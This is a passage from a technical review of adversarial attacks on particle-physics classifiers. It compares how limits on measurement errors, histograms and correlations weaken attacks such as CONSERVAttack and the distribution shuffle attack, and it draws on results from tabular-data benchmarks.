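For each task, Flek and colleagues compared the network with a few fixed cuts. The cuts for top-quark pairs require more than two jets, with the leading jet above 60 GeV and the second above 40 GeV. On the attacked events, these cuts accepted 39.4% of the signal and rejected 87.6% of the background, the same as before the attack. They conclude that cut-based methods are essentially unaffected, and attribute this to the simpler shape of the methods' decision regions.

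But the attack followed the network's gradients, and nobody attacked the cuts. Stein and colleagues point out that the samples that most degrade one model's performance do not necessarily degrade another's, so they generated a separate set for each model they tested.

The histogram term also limits the attack's effect on the cuts. If the distribution of the leading jet's momentum in top-quark events stays the same, so does the number of events above 60 GeV, even if individual jets change. The number of events that pass all three cuts also depends on how the features are correlated, but the attack left the linear correlations largely unchanged. A method that uses only these distributions was therefore very unlikely to fail the test.

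Attacking the 60 GeV threshold directly requires no gradient. With an error of 2% and a box of three standard deviations, the attacker can lower any leading jet between 60 and 63.8 GeV to below 60, and any second jet between 40 and 42.6 GeV to below 40. Suppose that the cuts accept 3,940 of 10,000 top-quark events, with 40 of these in each 1 GeV interval just above either threshold. The attack then removes about 255 events, and the efficiency drops from 39.4% to 36.9%, a larger loss than the network's. With a box of one standard deviation, it drops to 38.6%. With a more realistic jet error of 10%, a box of one standard deviation would lower it to about 35%.

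This attack would leave a dip in the histogram just above 60 GeV. The attacker could fill it by raising leading jets from between 56.6 and 60 GeV in events that fail another cut, since those events would still be rejected. The actual loss under all the penalties depends on how many such events there are, but a threshold is clearly not immune to changes of this size.

The other two sets of cuts use quantities that the attack's histograms don't cover, and both lost some performance. The cuts for quark jets use the number of tracks, the girth (the average distance of the tracks from the jet's axis, weighted by momentum) and a measure of how unevenly the tracks share the momentum. The missing-energy cut uses the sum of all track momenta. Flek and colleagues compare efficiency and rejection separately, although the cuts lost some of both and the network was tested at a fixed rejection. Adding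 efficiency and rejection allows a fairer comparison. The sum is 1 for a random selection, so the excess over 1 measures real separation.

| Task | Network: loss in the sum | Cuts: loss in efficiency | Cuts: loss in rejection | Cuts: loss in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pair or W pair | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.000 ± 0.004 | 0.000 ± 0.002 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| Quark or gluon jet | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.008 ± 0.005 | 0.007 ± 0.004 | 0.015 ± 0.006 |
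| Missing energy | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.004 ± 0.003 | 0.003 ± 0.003 | 0.007 ± 0.004 |

The errors in the last column treat the two losses as independent. Only the top-quark task shows a clear difference between cuts and network. For quark and gluon jets, the cuts lost about as much as the network. But the cuts' sum exceeded 1 by only 0.062 before the attack, so they lost about a quarter of their separation, while the network lost about 5%.

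The quark cuts were also a weak baseline because the attack could change their result only through girth, if the printed cuts are the ones Flek and colleagues used. One cut requires at most three tracks, and the attack cannot change the track count because it is a whole number. Another requires the momentum-sharing variable to be below 2.5, which is always true because this variable cannot exceed 1. The last, as printed, accepts a girth above 0.1 or above 0.5, which is the same as a girth above 0.1, so it selects broad jets, although Flek and colleagues describe quark jets as the narrower kind.

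### Did the smallest network lose the most?

Flek and colleagues note that the network with the fewest parameters suffered the largest relative loss. They suggest that this network depends on a few dominant features, whereas the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks, so small changes to any one track have less effect. Vulnerability would then depend more on how concentrated a network's representation is than on the network's size.

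The ranking of the three networks by performance lost is uncertain. In signal efficiency, the smallest network lost 0.007 ± 0.006 more than the graph network and 0.009 ± 0.006 more than the transformer, and neither difference is significant. In AUC, the differences are 0.015 ± 0.003 and 0.017 ± 0.004, both significant, but the smallest network started with the highest AUC, so its AUC had the furthest to fall. As a share of the AUC above 0.5, the losses are 7.9 ± 0.3% for the smallest network, 5.9 ± 1.5% for the graph network and 6.0 ± 2.4% for the transformer, which agree within their errors.

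Even a clear ranking would not isolate the effect of network size, because almost everything else changed too. The three networks solve different problems using different inputs. The error model for the missing-energy task allows almost no change in one of the two momentum components perpendicular to the beam. The attack on the transformer was also weaker, since its steps add up to at most 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, compared with 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 for the other two. The largest network may have lost the least performance because the attack moved its inputs less.

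The proposed explanation also has a problem. Spreading a decision over many inputs dilutes random noise, but it would protect a network from this attack only if something stopped the attacker from choosing changes whose effects add up. If a linear classifier divided the weight of one feature equally among 50 tracks with the same relative error, the worst combination of changes within the error bars would do as much damage as before.

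Other studies have compared networks on a single task, but they varied the simulation or the jets' contents instead of running an adversarial attack. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024), the classifiers that performed best also had the largest systematic uncertainties, which came mostly from theory. *Energy-Energy Flow Networks* (2025) compares five networks for jets and finds that ParticleNet, a graph network, performed best and was the least robust. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, warn that more complex models can learn peculiarities of the simulated training sample.

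These results suggest that performance may matter more than size. Stein and colleagues found the same within a single network, which became more vulnerable as training progressed and its AUC rose, even though its number of parameters didn't change. The three classifiers that Flek and colleagues attacked also fit this pattern, since the one with the highest AUC lost the most and the one with the lowest lost the least. But with only three classifiers, each for a different task, that could easily be a coincidence.

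Flek and colleagues may still be right that a network's structure affects its robustness. Two of the five networks in *Energy-Energy Flow Networks* are built so that splitting a particle in two or adding a very soft one hardly changes their output, and these two remained the most robust even when fully trained. To separate the effects of structure, size and performance, one could train networks of several types and sizes on the 12 top-quark inputs and attack each with the same uncertainties, penalties and number of steps.

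## Attacks that preserve the dataset's statistics but not each event's error bars

A *distribution-preserving attack* limits only the change to the statistics of the whole dataset, so it can move individual events far outside their error bars. For example, it can swap the momenta of two simulated jets, one of 60 GeV and one of 90 GeV, and leave the histogram of jet momentum unchanged. With a resolution of 10%, the swap moves the first jet by five standard deviations and the second by more than three, so a limit of three standard deviations on each jet's change would forbid it.

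Preserving the dataset's statistics is a reasonable limit because simulated events have no real counterparts, so physicists can check them only by comparing distributions. If the theory behind the simulation is wrong, for example about how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles, real events may differ from simulated ones by far more than the detector's resolution, and error bars would be too strict a limit on the attack.

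### A network that rewrites jets

Nachman and Shimmin's attack network was a step in this direction. Their signal jets came from fast Z bosons, whose decay products merge into a single jet, and their background was ordinary quark and gluon jets. They described each jet by up to 64 energy deposits, each with a transverse momentum and two angles, or up to about 200 numbers in total. A low-level classifier that used these numbers directly reached an AUC of 0.88. A high-level classifier that used only four quantities calculated from them (the jet's momentum, pseudorapidity and mass, and a measure of how clearly it has two cores) reached 0.79.

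The attack network g takes any jet J and returns an altered one. It can change each deposit's momentum by up to 2% and each angle by up to 0.02, but it can't add or split deposits. It learns to make signal jets score as background, and the penalty for disturbing a background jet is

λ · (f(J) − f(g(J)))² + Σᵢ λᵢ · (Oᵢ(J) − Oᵢ(g(J)))²

where f is the classifier's score and the Oᵢ are the jet's mass and transverse momentum. Signal jets have no such penalty, because physicists have no pure sample of real signal in which to check them. The network g receives no label, so it applies the same rule to signal and background. A consistent error in the simulation could in principle follow such a rule, whereas no physical process could consult the true label of each event.

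Nachman and Shimmin accepted the attack if the background distributions passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They allowed a gap of 0.04 for the mass and momentum and 0.02 for the score. These thresholds were rules of thumb, and they say real ones would depend on the amount of data and the known uncertainties. In a comparison with a precise prediction at a 5% significance level, a gap of 0.04 becomes detectable with about 1,200 events and a gap of 0.02 with about 4,600. A control region with more events would therefore need tighter thresholds.

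The attack reduced the low-level classifier's discovery significance by about 25% and the high-level classifier's by about 15%, at the score threshold a physicist would have chosen from the unaltered simulation. Nachman and Shimmin expected the high-level classifier to do better because it relies heavily on the jet mass, which the attack hardly changes. The low-level classifier was almost immune when they stopped training it as soon as it matched the high-level one. They also moved the deposits at random within the same bounds, a control that the later collider studies lack, but they give the result only as a curve.

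This attack was meant to preserve distributions, but it kept the mass and momentum of each background jet nearly fixed. Nachman and Shimmin imposed this constraint for practical reasons and suggested relaxing it. They wrote that an attack could produce jets that barely resemble any original, as long as it preserved properties of the whole sample, such as the mass distribution.

### Shuffling values between events

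*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) drops the limits on single events. Its Random Distribution Shuffle Attack first makes a fine histogram of every feature over the whole dataset. For each event, it picks a fixed number of features at random and replaces their values with random draws from their histograms. If the classifier's output changes, the attack keeps the new event. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. It needs no gradient, so it also works with black-box access.

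The draws roughly preserve the marginal distributions but destroy the correlations between the shuffled features. Flek and colleagues intended this, hoping that training on such events would make a network rely more on correlations. Their larger physics network, based on an existing design called TopoDNN, separates jets in top-quark events from jets in W-pair events. Its 87 inputs are the momenta and angles of a jet's 30 hardest constituents, excluding three angles that are always the same.

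To measure the change in a histogram, Flek and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance

D_JS = √( ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m) )

where p and q are the fractions of events in each bin before and after the attack, m is their average, and the sums run over all bins. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 0.83 for histograms that do not overlap. For the two physics networks in the paper, it was around 0.01. Saala, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, also compared the histograms with a chi-squared test. Projected gradient descent failed it at every strength he tried, with a p-value of 0. That is a low bar for the shuffle attack, since ordinary gradient descent makes no attempt to preserve histograms.

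Flek and colleagues report that the shuffle attack's fooling ratio rises with the number of shuffled features, but they plot the ratios without stating their values. High ratios would be unsurprising, because the attack can make up to 100 draws. If each draw has a 2% chance of changing the classifier's output, at least one of 100 draws succeeds 87% of the time, and with a 5% chance per draw this rises to more than 99%.

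When the attack shuffles all 87 features, only the original jet's label remains, so the classifier's "mistake" is disagreeing with a label that belonged to a different jet. The ratio is more meaningful when the attack shuffles only a few features and leaves the rest unchanged.

A 2025 contest tested the shuffle attack independently. The organisers used it on a TopoDNN-type network, and entrants had to build a classifier that could handle the resulting jets. Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) describe the winning entry in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*. Even after training on millions of shuffled examples, it classified about 72% of attacked jets correctly, compared with 88% of clean jets. These figures are accuracies rather than fooling ratios. The organisers had aimed the attack at a different network, so the shuffled events evidently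 caused trouble for more than one classifier.

A physicist would probably notice the shuffle attack through the standard comparison of correlation matrices, since the correlations vanish when the attack shuffles every feature. The marginal distributions could also reveal it, because the attack draws from histograms that mix both classes. If a dataset has equal numbers of top-quark and W jets, and some feature is high in 70% of the top-quark jets and 30% of the W jets, the mixed histogram has 50% high values before and after the shuffling. But in a control region that contains only W jets, the share rises from 30% to 50%. It may rise further, because the attack keeps only the draws that make a W jet look like a top-quark jet.

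### How CONSERVAttack chooses a change

CONSERVAttack, by Bechtle and colleagues, also tries to preserve the correlations. Like the fast gradient sign method, it uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each feature. It then lists possible new values in that direction, starting from a minimum change and increasing in equal steps. Alternatively, the user can set how many values to space evenly between the feature's current value and its highest or lowest value in the dataset.

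For each possible value, the attack calculates the effect on the histogram (D_JS) and on the correlation matrix C:

Δ_F = ‖C_after − C_before‖ / ‖C_before‖

Here ‖C‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The attack picks the value with the lowest

α · D_JS + β · Δ_F

or leaves the feature alone if every value exceeds a limit on D_JS or Δ_F. It repeats this ten times. By default it stops changing an event once the event fools the classifier, but still counts it in the histograms and correlations.

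The gradient determines the direction of each change. Among the values in that direction, the attack picks the one that gives the lowest D_JS, without considering whether another would do more damage to the classifier's score. The first changes are probably small, because a change within a single histogram bin leaves D_JS as it was. Once some events have left a bin, moving another event into the gap lowers D_JS, so the attack may choose a long jump. The formula doesn't limit the length of such a jump or compare it with the feature's measurement error. Bechtle and colleagues don't report how far individual events moved, so some of the changes may well fit within the error bars, but nothing in the method ensures it.

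### What the attack achieved

Bechtle and colleagues tested CONSERVAttack on a 30-input network for finding Higgs bosons and on a network based on TopoDNN. For each task, they trained ten networks from different starting values and attacked them all with the same settings. On the Higgs task, they also tried a variant of the attack that preserves the statistics only in a control region.

| Task | Where the limits apply | Mean fooling ratio | D_JS | Δ_F |
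|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson or background | Whole dataset | 0.89 | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
| Top-quark or W jets | Whole dataset | 0.675 | 0.045 | 0.182 |
| Higgs boson or background | Control region | nearly 0.8 | about 0.05 | about 0.09 |

For the variant, the distances describe only the control region.

The paper's fooling ratio counts every event whose predicted class changes. But the attack raises the loss for the true class, so events that the network already misclassifies should almost never flip, and the ratio can't be much higher than the network's accuracy. Either the Higgs networks classified about 89% or more of events correctly, or the ratio in practice covers only events that they had classified correctly, as it does in the paper on the shuffle attack.

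Top-quark and W jets can be easy to misclassify despite their lower ratio. In *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) attacked a similar network with no limit on the statistics and changed the classification of all 5,000 jets. The sizes of the changes to a jet's 87 features added up to about 0.0012 on average. CONSERVAttack's smallest change to a single feature in this task was 0.005, about four times as much if both papers scale the inputs the same way.

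### Are the changes within the uncertainties?

Bechtle and colleagues say that the marginal distributions and correlations stay well within their expected statistical uncertainties, but they judge this by looking at plots and set no threshold.

The reported distances allow a rough check. When two histograms differ only slightly, their typical relative difference per bin is about 2.8 · D_JS, weighted towards bins with more events. When physicists compare n real events with simulation, a difference of this size adds about 8n · D_JS² to χ². The attack used 200 bins, for which chance alone gives a χ² of 199 ± 20.

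| D_JS | Typical difference per bin | Added to χ² with 10,000 events | With 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 32 | 320 |
| 0.045 | 13% | 162 | 1,620 |

With 10,000 events, a distance of 0.02 would usually go undetected, but 0.045 would stand out by eight standard deviations. With 100,000 events, both would be obvious. Whether the changes stay within the statistical uncertainties therefore depends on the sample size, and for the top-quark task the sample would have to be small.

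Experiments also allow for systematic uncertainties, and the claim looks more plausible when these are included. Differences of 6% and 13% per bin are no larger than the 10–20% disagreement between data and simulation that Stein and colleagues describe as typical for jet classifiers. A physicist might well accept such histograms because the differences are within this typical disagreement, not because they look like random fluctuations.

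The same test works for the correlations. Every correlation matrix has ones along its diagonal, so the norm of the matrix for 30 features is at least √30. A Δ_F of 0.2 then means that a typical correlation between two different features has changed by at least 0.037. For the 87 features of the top-quark task, the reported Δ_F of 0.182 means a typical change of at least 0.02. The statistical error on a weak correlation is about 1/√n for n events, or 0.01 for 10,000 events, so these minimum changes are two to four times the error.

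A single number for the whole matrix can also hide a large change in the correlation between two features. If only one correlation in the Higgs data changed, it could fall from 0.8 to almost zero at a Δ_F of 0.2. Bechtle and colleagues show the two matrices side by side, so a change that large would be visible, but a numerical limit for each pair would be a better safeguard.

The attack's built-in limits don't prevent any of this, because they apply to each change separately and don't cap the total. In the Higgs task, one change could have a D_JS of at most 0.006 and a Δ_F of at most 0.0002, but the final Δ_F was as high as 0.2, a thousand times the limit for one change. To keep the attacked dataset within stated uncertainties, the attack would need to stop when the accumulated difference reached a threshold based on the sample size and the known systematic uncertainties.

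### Relations that histograms and correlations miss

Some of the altered events are impossible, regardless of how the histograms look, because CONSERVAttack can change a derived Higgs input, such as the ratio of two momenta, without changing the quantities used to calculate it.

Such a mismatch could not occur in real data, because the same software calculates the derived quantities for every event, real or simulated. The network was never trained on a ratio that disagrees with its two momenta, so its output for such an event is little evidence of how it would behave in an analysis where they always agree. Attacking only the primitive quantities, the remedy described earlier, would show how much of the 0.89 depends on mismatches, which is currently unknown.

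The top-quark task has a similar problem. The classifier receives the constituents in order of momentum, so the fifth can't have more momentum than the fourth. Neither the shuffle attack nor CONSERVAttack enforces this order. The shuffle attack draws each momentum separately, so when it redraws all 30, it almost certainly puts some out of order. CONSERVAttack may do so less often if its changes are small. Re-sorting the constituents after the attack would make the input valid, but the classifier might then label the jet correctly.

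### When signal and background trade places

Preserving the dataset's statistics, even exactly, also doesn't ensure that events still resemble their own class. In a test set with equal numbers of signal and background events, an attack could pair each signal event with a background event and swap their features but not their labels. The set would still contain the same combinations of features, so every histogram, correlation and other statistic that ignores the labels would be unchanged. But a classifier that got every original event right would now get every event wrong.

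Even a flawless classifier can therefore have a high fooling ratio. CONSERVAttack, as Bechtle and colleagues describe it, calculates its distances over a whole test set and pushes signal towards background and background towards signal. Some of its success could come from signal and background events trading places in this way. Calculating the distances separately for signal and background would rule this out, because each class would then have to keep its own distributions.

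A complete exchange would also show up in a control region, because the data there, which should be mostly background, would suddenly resemble signal. The variant of the attack with limits only in a control region is therefore closer to what an experiment can check. Bechtle and colleagues defined this region using the single feature that best separates the two classes, an estimate of the Higgs boson's mass. Events below the best threshold formed the control region, where the attack had to preserve histograms and correlations. Above the threshold, it could change events without limits.

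The fooling ratio was close to 1 above the threshold and noticeably lower in the control region below it. An overall ratio of 0.8 would mean a ratio of about 0.7 in the control region if a third of the events were above the threshold, and about 0.6 if half were. The value near 1 means little, because an attack without limits can turn any event into a typical member of the other class. Physicists also know more about the signal region than this variant assumes, since the calibration of jets and leptons, for example, applies there too.

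The overall ratio of nearly 0.8 is lower than the 0.89 of the original attack, although the limits now cover fewer events. This may be because the control region is smaller than the whole dataset, so each change disturbs its histograms more. The paper lists no settings for this variant, so they may also have been different. We therefore can't tell from the two ratios how much the limits weaken the attack.

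The attack also changes the estimated mass, and in a real comparison the altered mass would determine each event's region. An event from the signal region could end up with a mass below the threshold, and so appear in the control region with features that were never subject to any limit. Bechtle and colleagues don't say whether they sorted the events into regions again after the attack.

### A ring with two features

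Bechtle and colleagues also built a toy dataset with only two features, x₁ and x₂. The signal is a round cloud of points at the origin, and the background is a ring around it. The two features have no linear correlation in either class. They attacked only the background, so signal and background events could not swap places. The fooling ratio was 0.354.

They attribute the low value to the small number of features, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose the background forms a thin ring of radius R and the classifier labels everything within R/2 of the centre as signal. A background event can be in this zone only if its x₁ is between −R/2 and R/2, which is true of exactly one third of the events on the ring. If the histogram of x₁ stays the same, at most a third of the background can be inside the zone. If the zone extends to 0.6 R, the maximum is 41%. The measured ratio is in this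 range, assuming it counts only background events.

This kind of limit loosens as the number of features grows. For a thin shell in a very large number of dimensions, up to about 64% of the background could move to within R/2 of the centre without changing any marginal distribution or linear correlation. Each feature needs to change by only a small part of the total distance.

In the toy dataset, many of the successful events came from places where the ring crosses the axes. A point at (R, 0) already has the centre's x₂ and needs to change only x₁. Bechtle and colleagues describe the differences between the original and altered background histograms as quite prominent, so the ratio of 0.354 comes from an attack that would fail the usual checks.

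### A stricter measure of correlation

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's, measures only linear relationships. In the ring, x₁ and x₂ have a Pearson correlation of zero, although a point with x₁ near R must have x₂ near zero. *Distance correlation* also captures nonlinear relationships. It compares the distances between all pairs of events in one feature with the distances between the same pairs in the other, and is zero only if the two features are independent.

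When Bechtle and colleagues replaced Pearson correlation with distance correlation in the Higgs task, the fooling ratio fell. Distance correlation takes a lot of computation because the attack has to compare all pairs of events again for every change it considers, so they attacked only 2,500 events for training and 1,000 for testing. A smaller dataset weakens any version of the attack, since each change has a larger effect on the statistics. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of the correlation measure, they also ran the Pearson version on the same number of events. Its fooling ratio fell too, but stayed substantially above that of the distance-correlation version.

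This comparison suggests that the stricter measure makes the attack harder, but the settings also differed. For the test events, the limit on how much one change could disturb the correlations was 0.002 in the Pearson version and 0.00015 in the other, but these values aren't directly comparable because they refer to different kinds of correlation. The limit on D_JS is comparable, and was 0.02 in the Pearson version and 0.01 in the other. Some of the drop in the fooling ratio may therefore come from tighter limits rather than from the new measure.

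Distance correlation also misses some relationships if the attack calculates it for two features at a time. In the first section's example of three features whose product separates signal from background, any two features are independent, so every distance correlation is zero in both classes. An attack could reverse the product in every event without this check detecting the change.

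## How much strength each constraint costs

A constraint weakens an attack by the share of successful attacks that it prevents. Measuring this share takes two runs of the same search on the same classifier and the same events, one with the constraint and one without. Flek and colleagues report no unconstrained run on their three collider classifiers, so the share that their error bars prevent is unknown. Research on tabular data and a few partial comparisons in physics give some idea of how large such losses can be.

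Constrained attacks are compared with an unconstrained attack, which usually succeeds against an undefended network, as the attack by Stefanopoulos and Voskou did in the 2025 contest. An unconstrained attack succeeds less often against a hardened network, such as the image classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

The fooling ratio also cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. If the logits follow the bell curves described earlier and the two classes are equally common, the three collider classifiers are right about 76%, 65% and 62% of the time. A fooling ratio of 2–3% is therefore only 3–5% of what an unlimited attack could reach. The error bars may not explain all of the difference, because the penalties and the small number of steps also limited the attack.

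### Loans, patients and web addresses

The most direct evidence comes from tabular data, where each column has its own unit and meaning, as in a collision record. Many columns also depend on one another. In a loan record, for example, the monthly instalment has to be consistent with the amount, interest rate and term.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested several attacks on five types of network and four datasets. The URL dataset contains legitimate and phishing web addresses, with 63 features and 14 linear rules. LCLD contains loan applications with non-linear rules, WiDS contains intensive-care patients with 30 linear rules, and CTU contains normal and malicious network traffic with 360 linear rules. A rule can fix a feature, set its minimum and maximum, restrict it to whole numbers or categories, or relate it to other features. *A Unified Framework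 for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced the language for writing these rules.

None of these rules describes measurement error, and the only limit on the size of a change is an L2 distance of 0.5 for every dataset. The study therefore measures the effect of forbidding impossible records, not of limiting each feature to its error bar.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked only correctly classified records from the class that matters most (phishing addresses, rejected loans, malicious traffic and patients who died). They report the *robust accuracy*, the share of records still classified correctly after the attack. They counted an attack as a failure if it produced a record that broke a rule.

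They compared these attacks, among others:

- LowProFool follows the gradient and takes the importance of each feature into account, but ignores relations between features.
- CPGD is projected gradient descent with a penalty for every broken rule.
- CAPGD uses the same penalties but adapts its step size, keeps some momentum from earlier steps and also starts from a random point. After each step, it recalculates every feature that a rule defines in terms of others.
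- MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which searches without relying on the gradient.
- CAA runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records that CAPGD could not flip.

The table averages their robust accuracies, in per cent, over the five networks. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.4 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 27.6 |
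| LCLD | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 18.3 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| WiDS | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 45.2 |
| CTU | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

LowProFool found valid adversarial versions of only three records in the whole study, while CAPGD found them for more than 6,700. LowProFool may also have changed many labels with records that broke a constraint, but the scoring doesn't count those. Its score therefore doesn't show how strong it is without constraints, and the study doesn't report an unconstrained baseline.

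The table still puts an upper limit on how much the rules weaken an attack. No attack can push robust accuracy below zero, and CAA, which obeys every rule, removes 70% of the model's accuracy on the URL data and 81% on LCLD. Compared with an attack that removes all of it, the rules can therefore have weakened CAA by at most 30% and 19%. The limits are much looser for WiDS and CTU, at 59% and 68%. The true effects may be much smaller, since the distance limit would also have stopped some attacks that ignored the rules.

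### A weak search looks like a strong constraint

CPGD and CAPGD follow the same rules within the same distance, but against one network for the loan data, CPGD left robust accuracy at 67.0% while CAPGD cut it to 2.6%. A researcher who had run only CPGD would have wrongly concluded that the rules made the network safe.

The traffic data are a more extreme example. All three gradient attacks failed against all five networks, but MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. RLN's robust accuracy was still 94.0% after MOEVA's usual search. It fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the search iterations to 200, and to zero with 1,000, so the rules had made successful records hard to find but not impossible. Allowing larger changes made little difference.

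Each search also missed records that another one flipped. Across all datasets and networks, MOEVA flipped 953 records that neither CAPGD nor a third method could, and CAPGD flipped 477 that the other two missed. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of tabular networks, evaluates them with the combined attack, CAA.

The same caution applies to the physics results. The collider attack on top-quark events took 20 gradient steps and the large test of MiniFool on CMS jets took ten, so both may have missed allowed changes that would have fooled the classifier. A low fooling ratio from a short search is a lower limit on what an attacker could do within the error bars, and does not measure how much restricting attacks to the error bars protects the classifier.

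An attack's success also depends on the network it targets. On the loan data, under the same rules, CAA reduced RLN's accuracy to zero but left another network, STG, at 53.6%. Results from one classifier therefore can't show how much a constraint weakens attacks in general.

CAPGD recalculates dependent features, which is the remedy suggested earlier for derived inputs such as the momentum ratio in the Higgs dataset. Its results on the web address and loan datasets show that an attack can keep derived features consistent and still be strong. We can't assume the same for the Higgs classifier, because CAPGD was much less successful on the patient and network traffic datasets.

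### LowProFool in a physics study

Flek and colleagues ran LowProFool and the shuffle attack on the same networks and found comparable fooling ratios, although LowProFool had almost never succeeded in the study by Simonetto and colleagues. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the scoring. Flek and colleagues counted every correctly classified event that changed class, whether or not the altered event was possible. The datasets and attack settings also differed, so the scoring may not explain all of it.

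This is one of the few physics comparisons that change the type of limit while keeping the network and events the same. LowProFool keeps each event's change small without constraining the histograms, while the shuffle attack constrains the histograms but not the size of each event's change. At comparable fooling ratios, LowProFool's Jensen–Shannon distance was typically two to ten times larger than the shuffle attack's.

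With 200 bins and a threshold of two standard deviations, detecting a distance of 0.01 takes about 50,000 events, while a distance of 0.02 takes 12,500 and a distance of 0.1 takes 500.

Preserving the histograms alone therefore seems to weaken an attack only slightly, provided the attack can change individual events by any amount and break the correlations between features. For the TopoDNN network, shuffling more features raised the fooling ratio, the average change per event and the change in the correlations, but barely altered the histograms. These results come close to a curve of attack strength against lost correlation. But the change per event grew along with the change in the correlations, so it is unclear whether the attack succeeds because it breaks correlations or because it changes events so much.

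### The physics attacks side by side

The table collects the attacks on physics classifiers. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Attack and task | Limit per event | Histograms kept | Correlations kept | Second classifier spots attacked events | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest attack by Stefanopoulos and Voskou, top-quark or W jets | None, though the changes were tiny | No limit | No limit | — | 100% flipped |
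| Attack network by Nachman and Shimmin, Z-boson or ordinary jets | 2% on momenta, 0.02 on angles | Background mass, momentum and score | No limit | — | Discovery significance down by about 15% or 25% |
| Shuffle attack, top-quark or W jets | None | Yes, distance about 0.01 | No | — | Fooling ratio plotted without values |
| MiniFool, tau or electron neutrinos | Penalty based on 10% errors | No limit | No limit | — | 1 of 7 candidates flipped at s = 1 |
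| MiniFool, bottom-quark or other jets | Penalty on an arbitrary scale | No limit | No limit | — | AUC from 0.932 to 0.887 at s = 0.0003 |
| Gradient ascent, three collider tasks | Three assumed standard deviations | Yes, through a penalty | Largely, without a penalty | No, AUC of 0.495 for top-quark events | 2–3% flipped |
| CONSERVAttack, Higgs boson or background | None | Roughly, distance mostly below 0.02 | Roughly, Δ_F below 0.2 | Yes, leaving a fooling ratio of 5–8% | 89% flipped |
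| CONSERVAttack, top-quark or W jets | None | Roughly, distance 0.045 | Roughly, Δ_F 0.182 | Better than guessing | 67.5% flipped |

The rows of this table don't form a trade-off curve, because the tasks, networks and measures change from row to row. For example, the difference between the 89% for CONSERVAttack and the 2–3% for gradient ascent doesn't measure how much error bars weaken an attack. The 89% is for a Higgs classifier with 30 inputs, some of which the attack could make inconsistent with the others, while the 2–3% is for three other classifiers and an attack with two extra penalties.

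The per-event limits are also less comparable than they look, because the ones based on measurement errors use assumed percentages, some of which are far too small.

### The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison

The two rows on top-quark and W jets that give a fooling ratio offer the closest comparison between an unconstrained and a constrained attack, because both used networks of the TopoDNN type. The contest attack, which had no limit on the statistics, flipped every jet. CONSERVAttack flipped 67.5% while roughly preserving the histograms and correlations. If its network was right about 88% of the time, as the contest's winning classifier was on clean jets, 67.5% is about three quarters of the possible maximum.

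On this reading, the statistical limits reduce the attack's strength by between a quarter and a third. This estimate is rough because the networks were trained separately and the attacks had different aims. The reduction would probably be larger in a real analysis, which would need stricter limits on the histograms and so would stop more attacks.

Among the other comparisons, Bechtle and colleagues' comparison of two correlation measures comes closest to isolating a single constraint. Flek and colleagues' scans of s vary only the width of one constraint.

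CONSERVAttack appears to be weaker when the attacker doesn't have the target network and makes events for a similar one instead. Bechtle and colleagues trained ten Higgs networks that differed only in their random starting values, and tested each on the events CONSERVAttack produced for all ten. The average fooling ratio was about 0.7, including the events made for the network being tested. If those events fooled it at the usual rate of 0.89, the events made for the other nine fooled it at a rate of about 0.68.

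Not knowing the exact weights would therefore reduce the attack's strength by roughly a quarter. This figure is approximate because the test used different attack settings from those behind the 0.89. It is still useful for physics, because flaws in a simulation are not tailored to a network's weights. The score of 0.68 shows that most of the attack's success did not depend on the quirks of a single training run.

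### The missing experiment

A proper test would use one trained classifier and one set of events, and add the constraints one at a time. The top-quark classifier is a good candidate. It has only 12 inputs and 7,000 parameters, so attacks on its 10,000 test events take little compute. The physicists also configured the response of the simulated detector that produced its events, so they could take each feature's resolution from that configuration instead of guessing a percentage.

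A linear example indicates what such a test might find. Suppose all 12 features count equally, noise of the nominal size changes the logit with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the two classes are equally common. Suppose also that the logits in each class are normally distributed, consistent with the classifier's AUC of 0.842.

| Run | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| No limit | 76% |
| Box of three standard deviations | 39% |
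| Box of one standard deviation | 12% |
| Box of three standard deviations and the squared-pull penalty | 2.6% |
| Control: three standard deviations per feature, random signs | 7% |
| Control: Gaussian smearing of the nominal size | 2.4% |

The attacks flip only correct decisions, while the controls flip decisions in both directions. The fourth row uses the penalty weight of 0.5 from the collider paper but leaves out the histogram term. Moving every feature by a pull of z in the harmful direction lowers the logit of the true class by 0.485z, and the best pull for the attacker satisfies

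z = 0.485 · (1 − p′)

where p′ is the score of the true class after the attack. An event that ends exactly on the boundary has p′ = 0.5, so its features have moved by 0.24 standard deviations and its logit by 0.12. Only events that started with a score below 0.53 can flip. No pull can exceed 0.485, so the box of three standard deviations never comes into play.

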